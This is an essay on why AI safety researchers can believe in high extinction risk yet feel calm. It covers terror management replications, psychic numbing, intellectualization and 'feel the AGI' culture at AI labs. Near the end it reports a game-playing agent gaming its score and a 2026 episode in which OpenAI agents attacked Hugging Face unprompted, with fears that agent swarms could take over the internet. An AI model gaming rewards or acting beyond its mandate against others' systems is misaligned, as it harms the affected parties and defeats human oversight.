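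*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failed replications, with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled several of their own experiments and found an overall effect that did not differ significantly from zero, though they could not rule out problems with recruiting participants online. However, a psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for more than three decades, and so has no obvious motive to favour it, reports finding the effect over a dozen times in his own laboratory. His experience is hard to reconcile with the larger studies unless the effect depends on something about the participants or the setting that nobody has identified.

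### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They used several statistical methods to correct for missing results, and the methods gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, that most had too few participants, and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone repeating the experiments to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the 2010 figure, and to follow expert guidance closely.

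Ulrich Schimmack, who helped to develop one of those methods, read the same data more harshly on his blog, Replication Index. In *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), he argues that the data can't rule out that every significant result was a false positive, apart from 15 with unusually strong statistics, and that even these could come from errors or fraud. This doesn't show that the effect doesn't exist, because the same analysis is also compatible with small real effects in nearly all the studies.

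Schimmack's later post on Replication Index, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, alleges that Chen and colleagues entered one kind of test statistic as if it were another, which inflated their effect sizes. His corrected average effect is 0.12 or 0.17 standard deviations, depending on the method. His posts have not been peer reviewed, and he has a stake in defending his own method, but he describes a specific mistake that others can check.

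| Estimate | Basis | Difference between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, Martens and Faucher | 277 experiments, with no correction for missing results | 0.75 |
| Klein and colleagues | New data from 21 laboratories | 0.07 |
| Chen and colleagues | Published studies, corrected for missing results | 0.36 |
| Replication Index | The same studies, with the alleged error removed | 0.12 or 0.17 |

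Past studies had about 28 people in each group. A study of that size would detect a true difference of 0.36 standard deviations only about a quarter of the time, and a difference of 0.17 about a tenth of the time. A long run of significant results from such small studies is therefore probably due more to selective publication than to how people respond to death.

The theory's account of timing is also in doubt. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 students in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain. Some then completed words with missing letters, such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six, so the reminder does bring death to mind, but only slightly.

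The theory's supporters had assumed that people at first suppress thoughts of death, which later return outside awareness. They used this to explain why people often defended their values only after a delay. But the students produced more death-related words immediately after writing about death than after reading an article about a renovated hotel. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* argues that supporters added the assumption after the fact and can't keep ignoring the evidence against it.

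Rife and colleagues collected their data during the Covid-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on everyone's mind. The usual writing task may also be too weak to set off any defence. In a version where students made words from loose letters, only 76 of the 329 who had just written about death made any death-related words. That could explain why Klein and colleagues found so little. But most of the earlier successes used much the same task, and one too weak to produce the effect in 2,000 people should not have produced it in hundreds of groups of 28. Schindler and colleagues designed the experiments in *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience* to correct flaws they saw in earlier replications, but Rife and colleagues count them as another failure.

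The evidence does not rule out that people push away thoughts of death, and most people can remember trying to, as Tolstoy's Ivan Ilych did. But a terror management explanation of anyone's views on AI would need the more surprising claim that an unconscious fear of death shapes people's opinions about unrelated subjects, and the evidence for that claim is now weak.

### When nobody is left

Even if the theory is right about individual death, extinction poses a problem for it. A person who expects to die of cancer can take comfort in her daughter or in the bridge she designed. In an extinction, her daughter would die too, and nobody would be left to use the bridge.

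In *The Broken Connection* (1979), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described five ways in which people gain a sense of symbolic immortality: through their descendants, religion, their works, nature, and intense experiences in which time seems to disappear. He argued that the prospect of nuclear war undermines the sense of continuity on which these depend. Human extinction would leave people with no descendants and no one to appreciate their works. Nature might survive an AI that killed only humans, and religious believers could still expect an afterlife.

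In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines a person who knows that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler thinks many people in this position would still lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or having children. He concludes that people's confidence in their own projects depends on humanity's survival more than they realise.

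If Scheffler is right, the researcher should be in a worse position than a patient with a 30 percent chance of dying within ten years, because she faces losing her buffers along with her life, while the patient's would survive. Terror management theory therefore seems to predict that the researcher would be more frightened than the patient, or at least have to defend herself harder against the thought of death, but she sleeps well, which doesn't fit this prediction easily.

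One reply is that people may not connect extinction with the buffers they rely on. Schubert and colleagues found that most people don't see the loss of humanity's whole future as the worst part of extinction, so they may not see that loss as a threat to their own legacy either. This reply works better for the public than for the researcher, who has thought about the subject far more than most people.

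She may also have a buffer that others lack. Trying to prevent extinction gives her a role in something much larger than herself, and if the effort succeeds, everyone who lives afterwards will owe their existence partly to people like her. But that legacy also depends on humanity surviving. She can take reassurance from her work only if she focuses on the 70 percent chance of survival, or if her self-esteem comes from doing the work well, whatever the outcome.

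A few psychologists have tested reactions to collective threats. Wohl, Branscombe and Reysen (2010) found that people who thought their own group might die out felt anxious on its behalf and wanted to strengthen it. In *Drawing attention to global climate change decreases support for war* (2012), Pyszczynski and colleagues found that a reminder of death made people more supportive of peace if they had imagined a climate disaster affecting the whole world. This suggests that a shared danger might lead people to identify with humanity and not just their own country. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* that people who believed in the soul were more accepting of scenarios in which the world ends, as one would expect if they think heaven can outlast the Earth.

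These experiments come from the same tradition as the disputed ones, and the first two measured attitudes towards groups, not fear of extinction. No published experiment seems to have used human extinction by AI as the reminder. AI would be an unusual reminder, because some people who fear that it could kill everyone also hope that it will cure ageing and so offer them literal immortality.

### Believers, sceptics and converts

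Terror management theory can describe at least three reactions to AI risk. A believer feels nothing because her defences are working. A sceptic dismisses the risk because he denies that he is vulnerable. A convert joins the effort to prevent extinction because it offers her a heroic role. The theory could also explain why someone builds the technology. Taubman Ben-Ari, Florian and Mikulincer (1999) found that people who took pride in their driving drove more boldly after a reminder of death, although bold driving can kill. An engineer who takes pride in building powerful models might respond to the thought of death by building them faster.

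A theory that explains opposite results can still be informative if it predicts which one will occur, as physics does for a falling stone and a rising helium balloon. Terror management theory is similarly informative when it predicts that people will defend the values they already hold, as the students with negative views of prostitution did. It is much less informative when someone uses it only afterwards to attribute both one person's scepticism and another's conversion to a fear of death.

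If 80 percent of people in denial about death dismissed AI risk, and so did 80 percent of everyone else, a man's dismissal of the risk would be no evidence that he was in denial. An observer would need a sign that is more common among people in denial, such as changing the subject whenever a friend's illness comes up but happily discussing other technologies that might fail. Even a correct diagnosis would not show that he was wrong about AI. If the arguments for danger are good, Yann LeCun's very low estimate is wrong however he feels about dying. Likewise, a convert's wish to be a hero does not make her estimate too high.

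The theory makes testable predictions about AI. If people answered questions about their own death and then, after a delay, judged an essay calling AI risk a fantasy, committed believers in the risk should like the essay less than believers in a control group do, and committed sceptics should like it more than sceptics in a control group do. Psychologists would need about 240 believers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.36 standard deviations, and nearly 1,100 if the difference is 0.17. Field's survey of AI experts was much smaller than that, so the experiment might have to rely on members of the public with strong views.

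The researcher's calm is easier to test. Pushing a thought away takes effort, so if she is suppressing her fear, she should find that harder while concentrating on something else, such as remembering a long number. We would also expect her to avoid detailed descriptions of how an AI might kill people, or at least to find reasons not to finish them. If she is calm because nothing around her frightens her, having to remember the number should make no difference.

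Carlsmith sought out the thought of death when he asked how to picture an AI killing people. A supporter of terror management theory could reply that his question was an unconscious defence, asked only because he knew at some level that the answer would not frighten him. But the supporter could also have cited a refusal to ask as evidence of denial.

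## Numbing, dissociation and compartmentalization

The researcher thinks about extinction as part of her job, so she isn't avoiding the thought. Psychiatrists and social scientists have described several ways people can keep a danger in mind and still feel little about it. The terms are easy to confuse, but each implies something different about what has happened to the feeling, so each needs different evidence.

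### Numbing in Hiroshima

Robert Jay Lifton began interviewing survivors of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima in 1962. According to *Beyond the “Empire of Trauma”*, a history of such research, he was struck that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study in the seventeen years since the bombing. Many survivors told him that they had stopped feeling soon after the explosion. They could see people around them dying horribly but had no emotional reaction. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off", or "psychic numbing" when it lasted. In an interview with Michigan Public (2023), he defined numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel".

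Numbing also affected people who came to help. One man who had cleared away corpses told Lifton that they came to seem like goods to be handled. He still knew they were dead bodies, but he thought nobody could have done the work if they had been sentimental. Lifton noticed something similar in himself. His first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within a few days the same horrors affected him less, and he could continue his research.

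All these people knew the facts but had lost a feeling that the facts would normally produce. The feeling would presumably return once they were safe or had finished the work, though some survivors stayed numb for years. Lifton told Michigan Public that after great trauma people either "close down or open out", and that they sometimes need silence because they cannot yet speak.

Lifton later applied the idea of numbing to people who had never been near a bomb. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he says that the hydrogen bomb's capacity to end the world was "taken in, but suppressed" with a good deal of numbing. Kirkus Reviews, discussing one of his later books, reports that he thought numbing, rather than repression, threatened to become the typical modern response to mass death. Unlike repression, which pushes an idea out of awareness, numbing dulls the feeling while the person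 remains aware of the idea.

This extension is a bigger step than it seems. The survivors were surrounded by corpses, so it was remarkable that they felt nothing. Someone who reads about a hydrogen bomb may never have had a strong feeling to lose, because people rarely fear a distant danger they can't picture. An AI researcher is more like that reader than like the survivors. A hostile reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused Lifton of treating the survivors in *Death in Life* (1968) as "a bunch of neurotics". The charge seems unfair where survivors themselves reported that their feelings had gone, but it is a reasonable worry when an observer attributes numbness to people who never complained of it.

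### When the world seems unreal

In dissociation, the self or the world seems unreal, or feelings are cut off from awareness. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, distinguishes depersonalization from derealization. In depersonalization, people feel detached from their own thoughts, body or actions, as if watching themselves from outside, and their emotions may seem absent. In derealization, their surroundings seem dreamlike, foggy or lifeless. In both states, they still know that this is only how things seem. Around half of adults have had at least one brief episode, often when exhausted or under stress. Clinicians diagnose a disorder only if the experiences persist or recur, cause significant distress or impairment, and have no better explanation, such as a drug.

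Carlsmith's remark that the danger "didn't feel real" was about a future event that he had read and talked about. This differs from derealization, in which people's immediate surroundings seem unreal to them, and they usually notice and dislike the feeling. Carlsmith doesn't say that the kitchen where he asked how an AI might kill people seemed unreal.

The researcher reports nothing like this. But if she felt that she was watching herself from across the room as she read a new paper, or if her colleagues began to look like actors on a stage, a more vivid story about AI would probably not restore her feelings and might make her worse. Such episodes tend to pass as the stress or exhaustion does.

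### Leaving the danger at the office

Compartmentalization means keeping a belief active in some settings, such as work, and inactive in others. A surgeon who forgets about her patients during her daughter's birthday party is doing this, and there is nothing wrong with her. She could describe their conditions if asked. At the party she lacks both the thought and the feeling, whereas the man clearing corpses had the thought all day without the feeling. Both should return if the hospital calls her.

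Stanley Cohen, a sociologist who studied how people respond to atrocities, described three kinds of denial in *States of Denial* (2001). In literal denial, people deny that something is happening. In interpretive denial, they admit that it is happening but give it a milder name, as when a government calls torture "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and what the facts mean, but not the moral, political or psychological implications. For example, a man watches a report about a famine and agrees that it is terrible, but thinks it has nothing to do with him.

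He may even cry at the report, so arousing his feelings would not necessarily end the denial. Showing him something he could do and couldn't easily leave to others would probably help more. Bengio may have been describing this kind of denial when he later said he had been looking the other way. The researcher's pay cut is evidence against implicatory denial, at least about her career. She could still be in denial about other implications, for instance if she has never asked herself whether she should warn her family.

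### A detached commentary

Intellectualization means treating a threat as a technical or abstract problem, so that thinking about it takes the place of feeling it. Someone who does this may know more about the danger than anyone around them. The feeling should return when something interrupts the analysis, such as the name of a person who would die.

Speisman, Lazarus and colleagues tried to produce this effect in a laboratory in 1964. Kestenbaum (1982), in *A Study of the Defense Mechanism of Intellectualization*, describes the experiment in detail. Students and airline executives watched a silent anthropological film of an initiation rite in Australia, in which men cut adolescent boys' genitals with a piece of flint. Some saw it without sound, and others heard one of three commentaries:

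- The intellectualizing commentary described the rite as a scientist might. When a boy showed distress, it remarked that the surgical technique was crude but that the men followed it carefully.
- The denial commentary left out the threat and stressed the benefits. At the same moment, it said that the boy was beginning to look forward to the happy end of the ceremony.
- The trauma commentary emphasised the horror.

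The experimenters measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and asked viewers afterwards about their mood and tension. Over the whole film, average skin conductance was significantly lower with the intellectualizing and denial commentaries than with the trauma commentary. It was not significantly lower than with no sound, although comparisons at particular points in the film did show a difference. Heart rate did not differ significantly between the groups, and viewers' own reports hardly differed, so there is little sign that the detached commentaries made people feel calmer, even though they sweated less.

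Jones got clearer results by comparing a highly intellectualizing soundtrack with a less intellectualizing one. Viewers who heard the first sweated less at five especially stressful points and reported less anxiety. Lazarus and Alfert showed that a denial commentary worked at least as well when people heard it before the silent film as when they heard it during the film, so it didn't work merely by distracting them. If intellectualization works the same way, someone who first learns about AI risk from a technical paper may have a detached way of thinking about it before she ever pictures it, though the experiment didn't test this.

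Kestenbaum thought the 1964 commentary had directed viewers' attention to the technique and away from the boys' pain. To test whether thinking itself reduces feeling, he showed the film to 48 male students. He asked some to concentrate on it and try to understand what the people in it were going through, and told the others only to watch. Those asked to think sweated less, but the difference was significant only after he excluded participants with extreme or negative readings. Heart rates and self-reports were inconclusive. This is weak evidence that thinking hard about something terrible makes it less upsetting.

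### Calm reports and busy hearts

People can also try to detach themselves without a commentary. In *The self-control of emotional reactions to a stressful film* (Koriat, Melkman and colleagues, 1972), 115 male students watched an industrial safety film that shows several accidents, including one in which a saw drives a board through a man's abdomen. After two ordinary viewings, 78 of them watched it once while trying to get as involved as they could and once while trying to stay detached, with the order varying between students. The other 37 kept watching normally.

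When the men tried to detach themselves, they reported feeling considerably less aroused than the first time they saw the film, but their heart rates rose about as much as those of the men watching normally. At the third viewing, the average rise around the accidents was 14.8 beats per minute for the men trying to stay detached and 14.2 for the others. At the fourth, the figures were 12.5 and 11.9. Neither difference was significant. The instruction may not have changed the men's physical response, or the effort of staying detached may have raised their heart rates and hidden a calming effect.

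The most common way of staying detached was to remember that it was only a film. Many men also concentrated on how the film had been made. Men who used either method tended to be less aroused, and Koriat and colleagues concluded that the most effective methods involved some denial that the events were real. Far fewer men concentrated on what had caused the accidents and how to prevent them. This is the listed method closest to AI safety work, and the study does not report it as effective. An AI safety researcher who spends her day on prevention can't keep telling herself that the danger is fictional, so the study gives little reason to think that her work is what keeps her calm.

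Another suggestion from Koriat and colleagues fits her case better. They thought people naturally felt involved when watching a film of someone being injured, and that detachment took extra mental work. They speculated that with more abstract threats to society, people might start out detached and have to work to feel involved. If so, only her tears would need a special explanation, since calm would be her starting point.

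Later research also suggests that a person's physical responses can fail to match the feelings she reports. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 78 studies. Reappraisal, which includes taking a more objective perspective on something upsetting, had small and inconsistent effects on heart rate, sweating and similar measures. It had more consistent, medium-sized effects on the muscles people use to frown and on how hard they blink when startled. In an experiment in *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, people who suppressed their feelings during a distressing video reported slightly less fear than others, but their skin conductance and heart rate were no different. To test whether safety researchers are distancing themselves from fear, psychologists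 should therefore measure frowning and startle responses as well as heart rate.

### People who work on catastrophes

In 1984 Carol Cohn, an American feminist scholar, attended a summer course on nuclear strategy and then spent a year among the civilian experts who write about it. She described the experience in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). The experts talked about "clean bombs" and "collateral damage". She contrasted a description of burned people in Hiroshima with an official's account of damage to communications systems in a "nuclear environment". She learned the language, enjoyed speaking it, and found that the more she used it, the less nuclear war frightened her.

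This is one critic's account of her own mind. But she was afraid at first and noticed the fear fading as she learned to speak like an expert, even though the missiles were as dangerous as before. That makes her a better example of intellectualization than someone who was never afraid.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was more cautious about diagnosing the experts. For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he studied weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and the activists who protested against it. The scientists came to trust nuclear deterrence, and each successful test made them feel more in control of the weapons. The activists learned to be afraid, partly through talks and workshops that encouraged them to picture a nuclear war. On Gusterson's account, both groups had learned how to feel. Calling the scientists numb assumes that the activists' fear is the normal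 reaction.

His argument makes it harder to treat anyone's calm as a symptom, but it doesn't fully explain the researcher's calm. The Livermore scientists generally believed that their weapons made war less likely, so by their own standards they had little reason to be afraid. The researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance of extinction. Her colleagues may have taught her to discuss that figure calmly, but not because they think the danger is small.

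The sociologist Kari Norgaard found something closer to this gap in a Norwegian community during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, when snow came late. In *Living in Denial* (2011), she reports that residents knew about climate change but seldom talked about it. She draws on Cohen's implicatory denial, but thinks the residents maintained it together rather than each pushing the thought away alone. The topic made people feel helpless or guilty, and local ideas about polite conversation and emotional toughness helped them avoid it. A safety researcher's friends could similarly help her avoid thinking about AI catastrophe by never asking about her work.

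Climate scientists are probably the closest comparison, because they too accept a danger and study it every day. Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small number of them in Australia for "Keeping the heart a long way from the brain" (2017). The scientists emphasised dispassion, made jokes, suppressed painful feelings and switched off from work. Head and Harada call this emotional labour, the effort of managing one's feelings as part of a job.

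Much of this was deliberate, so it was not a defence mechanism as *Seven Pillars of Defense Mechanism Theory* (Cramer, 2009) uses the term, which is for unconscious mental processes. A scientist who decides not to think about sea levels at the weekend is compartmentalizing, but she knows she is doing it and could explain it to an interviewer.

### Testimony from AI safety

There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers. The closest evidence is testimony, such as *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a conversation between Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov. Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist with several clients who work on AI safety. Both think the danger is serious, and they warn that they see the other side's coping mechanisms more easily than their own.

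Meindertsma thinks AI safety attracts people who are "extremely good at compartmentalization". They can explore frightening hypotheticals without feeling bad, which helps them take the argument seriously but also lets them keep it from affecting them emotionally. This sounds more like intellectualization than compartmentalization, since he is describing people who think about the danger at length. Their calm might not be a defence at all. If someone could calmly discuss the end of the world at sixteen, before she had heard of AI risk, her calm at thirty doesn't show that she has lost a feeling. Psychologists would have to test people before they joined the field and again a few years later to separate the effects of selection and training.

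Meindertsma thought about AI safety for about seven years without being scared. Then he saw GPT-4 and pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for perhaps two months he cried every few days. Most of the men in the accident film experiment, when asked to get involved, also imagined the accidents happening to them. It is unclear whether Meindertsma had been holding back fear during those seven years or had just never pictured anything that frightened him. He now says he sometimes has to hide from the truth to function.

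Ivanov says of the catastrophe he expects, "There is no image in my head." Yet he had panic attacks in 2022 after reading a conversation with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, so people don't need a clear picture of the disaster to fear it. Later, when poor health kept him from working for a couple of months, he noticed he wasn't thinking much about AI risk. His case is a clearer example of compartmentalization than the ones Meindertsma describes, because the thought faded when he was away from work.

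Most of the AI safety workers who see Ivanov for therapy are anxious about existential risk. Some fear for their children, some fear dying young, and others are too anxious to work, which makes them more anxious. He points out that his sample is small and biased, and people who see a therapist are more likely to be distressed. We therefore can't estimate from his clients how many people in the field are calm, but their anxiety does show that working on AI safety doesn't reliably make people numb.

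### Interpreting the researcher's calm

These ideas predict different things about the researcher, most of which she could simply be asked.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbing | AI once frightened her, and the fear faded while her estimate stayed the same | She was never frightened in the first place |
| Depersonalization or derealization | She or her surroundings seem unreal, and she notices | Everything feels ordinary |
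| Compartmentalization | The danger seldom crosses her mind away from work | She often thinks about it at home and stays calm |
| Intellectualization | When someone mentions the people who would die, she gets upset or returns to the technical details | She discusses those people as calmly as the details |
| Implicatory denial | She never asks what her estimate requires of her | She makes costly choices because of it |
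| Nothing to set off fear | She is willing to picture the disaster, and becomes afraid when she does | She makes excuses to avoid vivid accounts |

A new model moved her to tears one evening, which counts against the idea that she is numb to AI in general, though she could still have been numb before and after that evening. Her reaction is consistent with intellectualization if the model interrupted her usual analysis, but it is equally consistent with her having had no earlier reason to be afraid. Compartmentalization is hard to assess without knowing what she thinks about at dinner. She may also do several of these things, for instance by concentrating on technical details at work and forgetting the subject at home.

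A safety researcher's calm alone is poor evidence of dissociation. About 2 percent of people have depersonalization/derealization disorder at some point in their lives. Suppose that 2 of every 100 safety researchers had it now, and that both of them and half of the other 98 seemed calm. Only 2 of the 51 calm researchers, or about 4 percent, would have the disorder. Even that estimate may be too high, because many people with the disorder are distressed by it and might not seem calm.

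A friend who is worried about her would learn more by asking whether things ever seem unreal to her, and what she does when she notices she is thinking about extinction at home. She might answer that she deliberately stops thinking about it at six o'clock so she can enjoy dinner. That may or may not be good for her, but it would explain why she is calm in the evenings without assuming an unconscious process.

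## "Feeling the AGI" inside AI companies

Employees at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, urged each other to "feel the AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do more or less anything a human mind can. The people who used the phrase did not all have danger in mind, though it sounds like advice for closing the gap between what people believe about AI and what they feel.

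### From a party chant to a farewell

The phrase became known through Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he repeated it constantly and led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. In *Ilya Sutskever would get up on tables to give speeches*, Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, recalls Sutskever's earlier impassioned speeches about a future like science fiction.

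Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute says that people at OpenAI often used the phrase "in some tongue-in-cheek ways", but that it also had a serious meaning, which was "refusing to forget" how remarkable the technology already was.

Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former employees, describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, adding that going inside would be optional. Al-Sibai writes in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* that two other people at the meeting confirmed he mentioned a bunker.

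Sutskever said the bunker was needed because governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists who built it would need protection (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). It was meant to keep out people, and would be little use against an AI that could kill everyone. He also worried about AI itself. Hao and Warzel report that for a leadership retreat in 2023 he commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that doesn't share human aims, and set it on fire.

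Jan Leike gave the phrase a more sombre meaning in May 2024, less than eighteen months after it had been a party chant. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to build superintelligent AI safely, promising it 20 percent of its computing power. When Leike resigned, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a farewell message, he told his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with appropriate gravitas, as Fortune (2024) reported.

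### Expectation, excitement and fear

Someone who "feels the AGI" may expect advanced AI soon, be excited about it, or be afraid of it. Sutskever's chant combined expectation with excitement. Leike also assumed that powerful AI was coming, but he asked people to act with gravitas. He didn't say he was frightened, and people can act seriously without any particular feeling.

People can expect AGI without fearing it. One of the researchers who heard the bunker remark told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that building AGI would "bring about a rapture". In Christian belief the rapture carries the faithful up to heaven, so people who expect one usually look forward to it. Sutskever may not have put it that way himself, but the colleague was describing strong feeling with very little dread.

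The 30 percent researcher has the expectation but less of either feeling. She gives extinction from AI a 30 percent chance within ten years, so she almost certainly thinks that very powerful AI might arrive in that time. She could therefore join in the chant sincerely and still sleep well that night. If a colleague said that she "really feels the AGI", we would learn little about whether she was afraid.

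Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark separated expectation from fear in a conference speech in Berkeley that he published as *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He defined a "technology optimist" as someone who thinks that people can build AGI, that it is powerful and confusing, and that it may come soon. By this definition, a person who expected AGI to kill everyone next year would be an optimist. Clark called himself one and added that he was "also deeply afraid."

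### What insiders said in 2025 and 2026

Clark began his speech by recalling that, as a child, he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and feared they were creatures. When he turned on the light, they were only clothes on a chair. He said that with AI, people have turned on the light and found real creatures, but some would rather believe they are only clothes. Like Hinton's tiger cub, the image presents AI as a living creature.

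He gave two main reasons for being afraid. The first is that AI systems develop complicated goals that don't quite match what people want. He recalled a program OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game, which never finished the race because it could score more by driving in circles, crashing into walls and catching fire. He thinks a modern chatbot that tries to be "helpful" has the same basic problem. The second is that AI systems have begun to contribute to the tools and code used to make their successors. He also finds it scary that new models increasingly seem to recognise what they are. He says he would be just as afraid whether or not they are truly self-aware, because nobody can fully explain or predict them.

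Clark noticed that people at the conference had spent the weekend talking about AI but had said relatively little about how they felt. "But we all feel anxious! And excited! And worried!" he told them. His descriptions of his own fear vary. He is "deeply afraid" in the middle of the speech and "a little frightened" at the end, and he also uses "a little frightened" for how he and Dario Amodei felt at OpenAI around the time of GPT-2, in 2019. Taken literally, these phrases could mean that his fear had grown a great deal in six years or not at all. He probably chose them to suit the mood of each passage, which is a reason not to treat such words as measurements.

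Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, has been more guarded. In a January 2026 essay he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also thought the world was now considerably closer to real danger (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

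The strongest personal feeling at the start of Amodei's essay is urgency about developing AI that can cure people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. "I feel the urgency personally," he writes. When he turns to the risks, he writes about concerns and about what has convinced him. He may be just as afraid as Clark, but he can only imagine the swarm, unlike the illnesses he has lived through.

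The largest collective statement, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out between the speech and the essay. Employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July. The letter's website soon listed 1,171, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the day after the letter's release, gave 1,224. Amodei, Clark and Leike signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

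Employees at the biggest AI companies signed a letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of AI development, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates this request by describing them as urging the government to slow development. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, points out that it avoids spelling out the threat to human survival, so people with different views of the risk could sign it. He nevertheless concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some may be, but their signatures can't establish that, because someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and feels calm could also want governments to be able to slow AI development.

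The comments that some signatories added are more revealing. When the letter had 1,171 signatures, 76 of them, or about one in fifteen, came with a comment. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that even after three years of evaluating what AI can do, he found the recent pace "a shock". Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks" but didn't mention any feeling.

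### What working there might do to people

Working at an AI company might make the danger feel more real or less real. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the evidence for these possibilities varies a good deal.

The best-supported idea is that early and repeated contact with new models strengthens belief. Clark describes himself as sceptical by temperament, and says he gave in after a decade of being "hit again and again in the head" by new abilities. Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, wrote in her comment on the letter that AI surprises her every few months however often she revises her predictions. These are only personal reports, and both describe a change in expectations more than in fear. Sutskever was also giving speeches about the future when the models could do very little, so some of the strongest believers had these feelings before they saw capable models.

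There is good evidence that OpenAI employees shared a special vocabulary, but none that it changed how they felt. People may have chanted because they already felt something, or because everyone else at the party was chanting. Carol Cohn found that learning the language of nuclear strategists made her less afraid, so shared language doesn't always make a danger feel more real. "Feel the AGI" is not a euphemism like the strategists' "clean bombs", but it doesn't help anyone picture a disaster either.

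Using AI every day could make highly capable AI seem either more real or less real to employees, though this is mostly conjecture. An engineer who watches a model finish a week's work in an afternoon may find it easier to believe in machines that outperform people. But Gendler's account of habit suggests that she will also get used to it. Sutskever said in a 2025 interview, "We get used to things pretty fast" (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). If employees do get used to it, they might need a slogan about refusing to forget.

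A sense of agency might also dull fear, as successful tests seem to have done for the weapons scientists Gusterson studied. Clark says he takes joy and optimism from seeing so many people work on the problem, but he doesn't say this makes him less afraid. The idea is therefore still a plausible guess about AI companies, based on another industry.

Money certainly matters to some employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes from Hao's account of November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and employees feared losing a chance to sell their shares. OpenAI also appears to have had contracts under which people who criticised the company could lose their equity. These facts suggest that money can affect which side employees take and what they say in public. There is no direct evidence on whether money or status makes them less frightened of AI, though an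 engineer whom journalists and ministers consult may find it easier to believe that the future is in good hands.

A company could test these ideas by asking new employees what their p(doom) is and how often they feel afraid, repeating the questions every six months, and comparing the answers with those of people who turned down the same job.

### Whether conduct changed

Leike told his colleagues to "feel the AGI" and act accordingly, so he evidently hoped that the feeling would change their behaviour. Sutskever, who also used the phrase, was worried about how OpenAI was handling its technology and helped to remove Altman in November 2023. He changed his mind within days, when he realised that the staff were siding with Altman. His strong feelings about AGI may have moved him to act, but they didn't outweigh the pressure from his colleagues.

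Others resigned. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people besides Sutskever and Leike who had left OpenAI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left later that year, described the race to build AGI as a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). Announcing his departure, he said he was "pretty terrified", and that when he thought about how much to save for retirement he wondered whether humanity would last that long. His fear and his decision to leave were consistent with what he said. The researcher, by contrast, pays into her pension without wondering whether humanity will survive until she retires.

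Most of the best-known people who left OpenAI kept working on advanced AI. Sutskever started a company to build superintelligence, Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a newer company. Clark and Amodei were already a little frightened in the days of GPT-2, and they later helped found Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models in the world. Fear seems to have affected where these people worked and what they worked on more than whether they worked on advanced AI at all.

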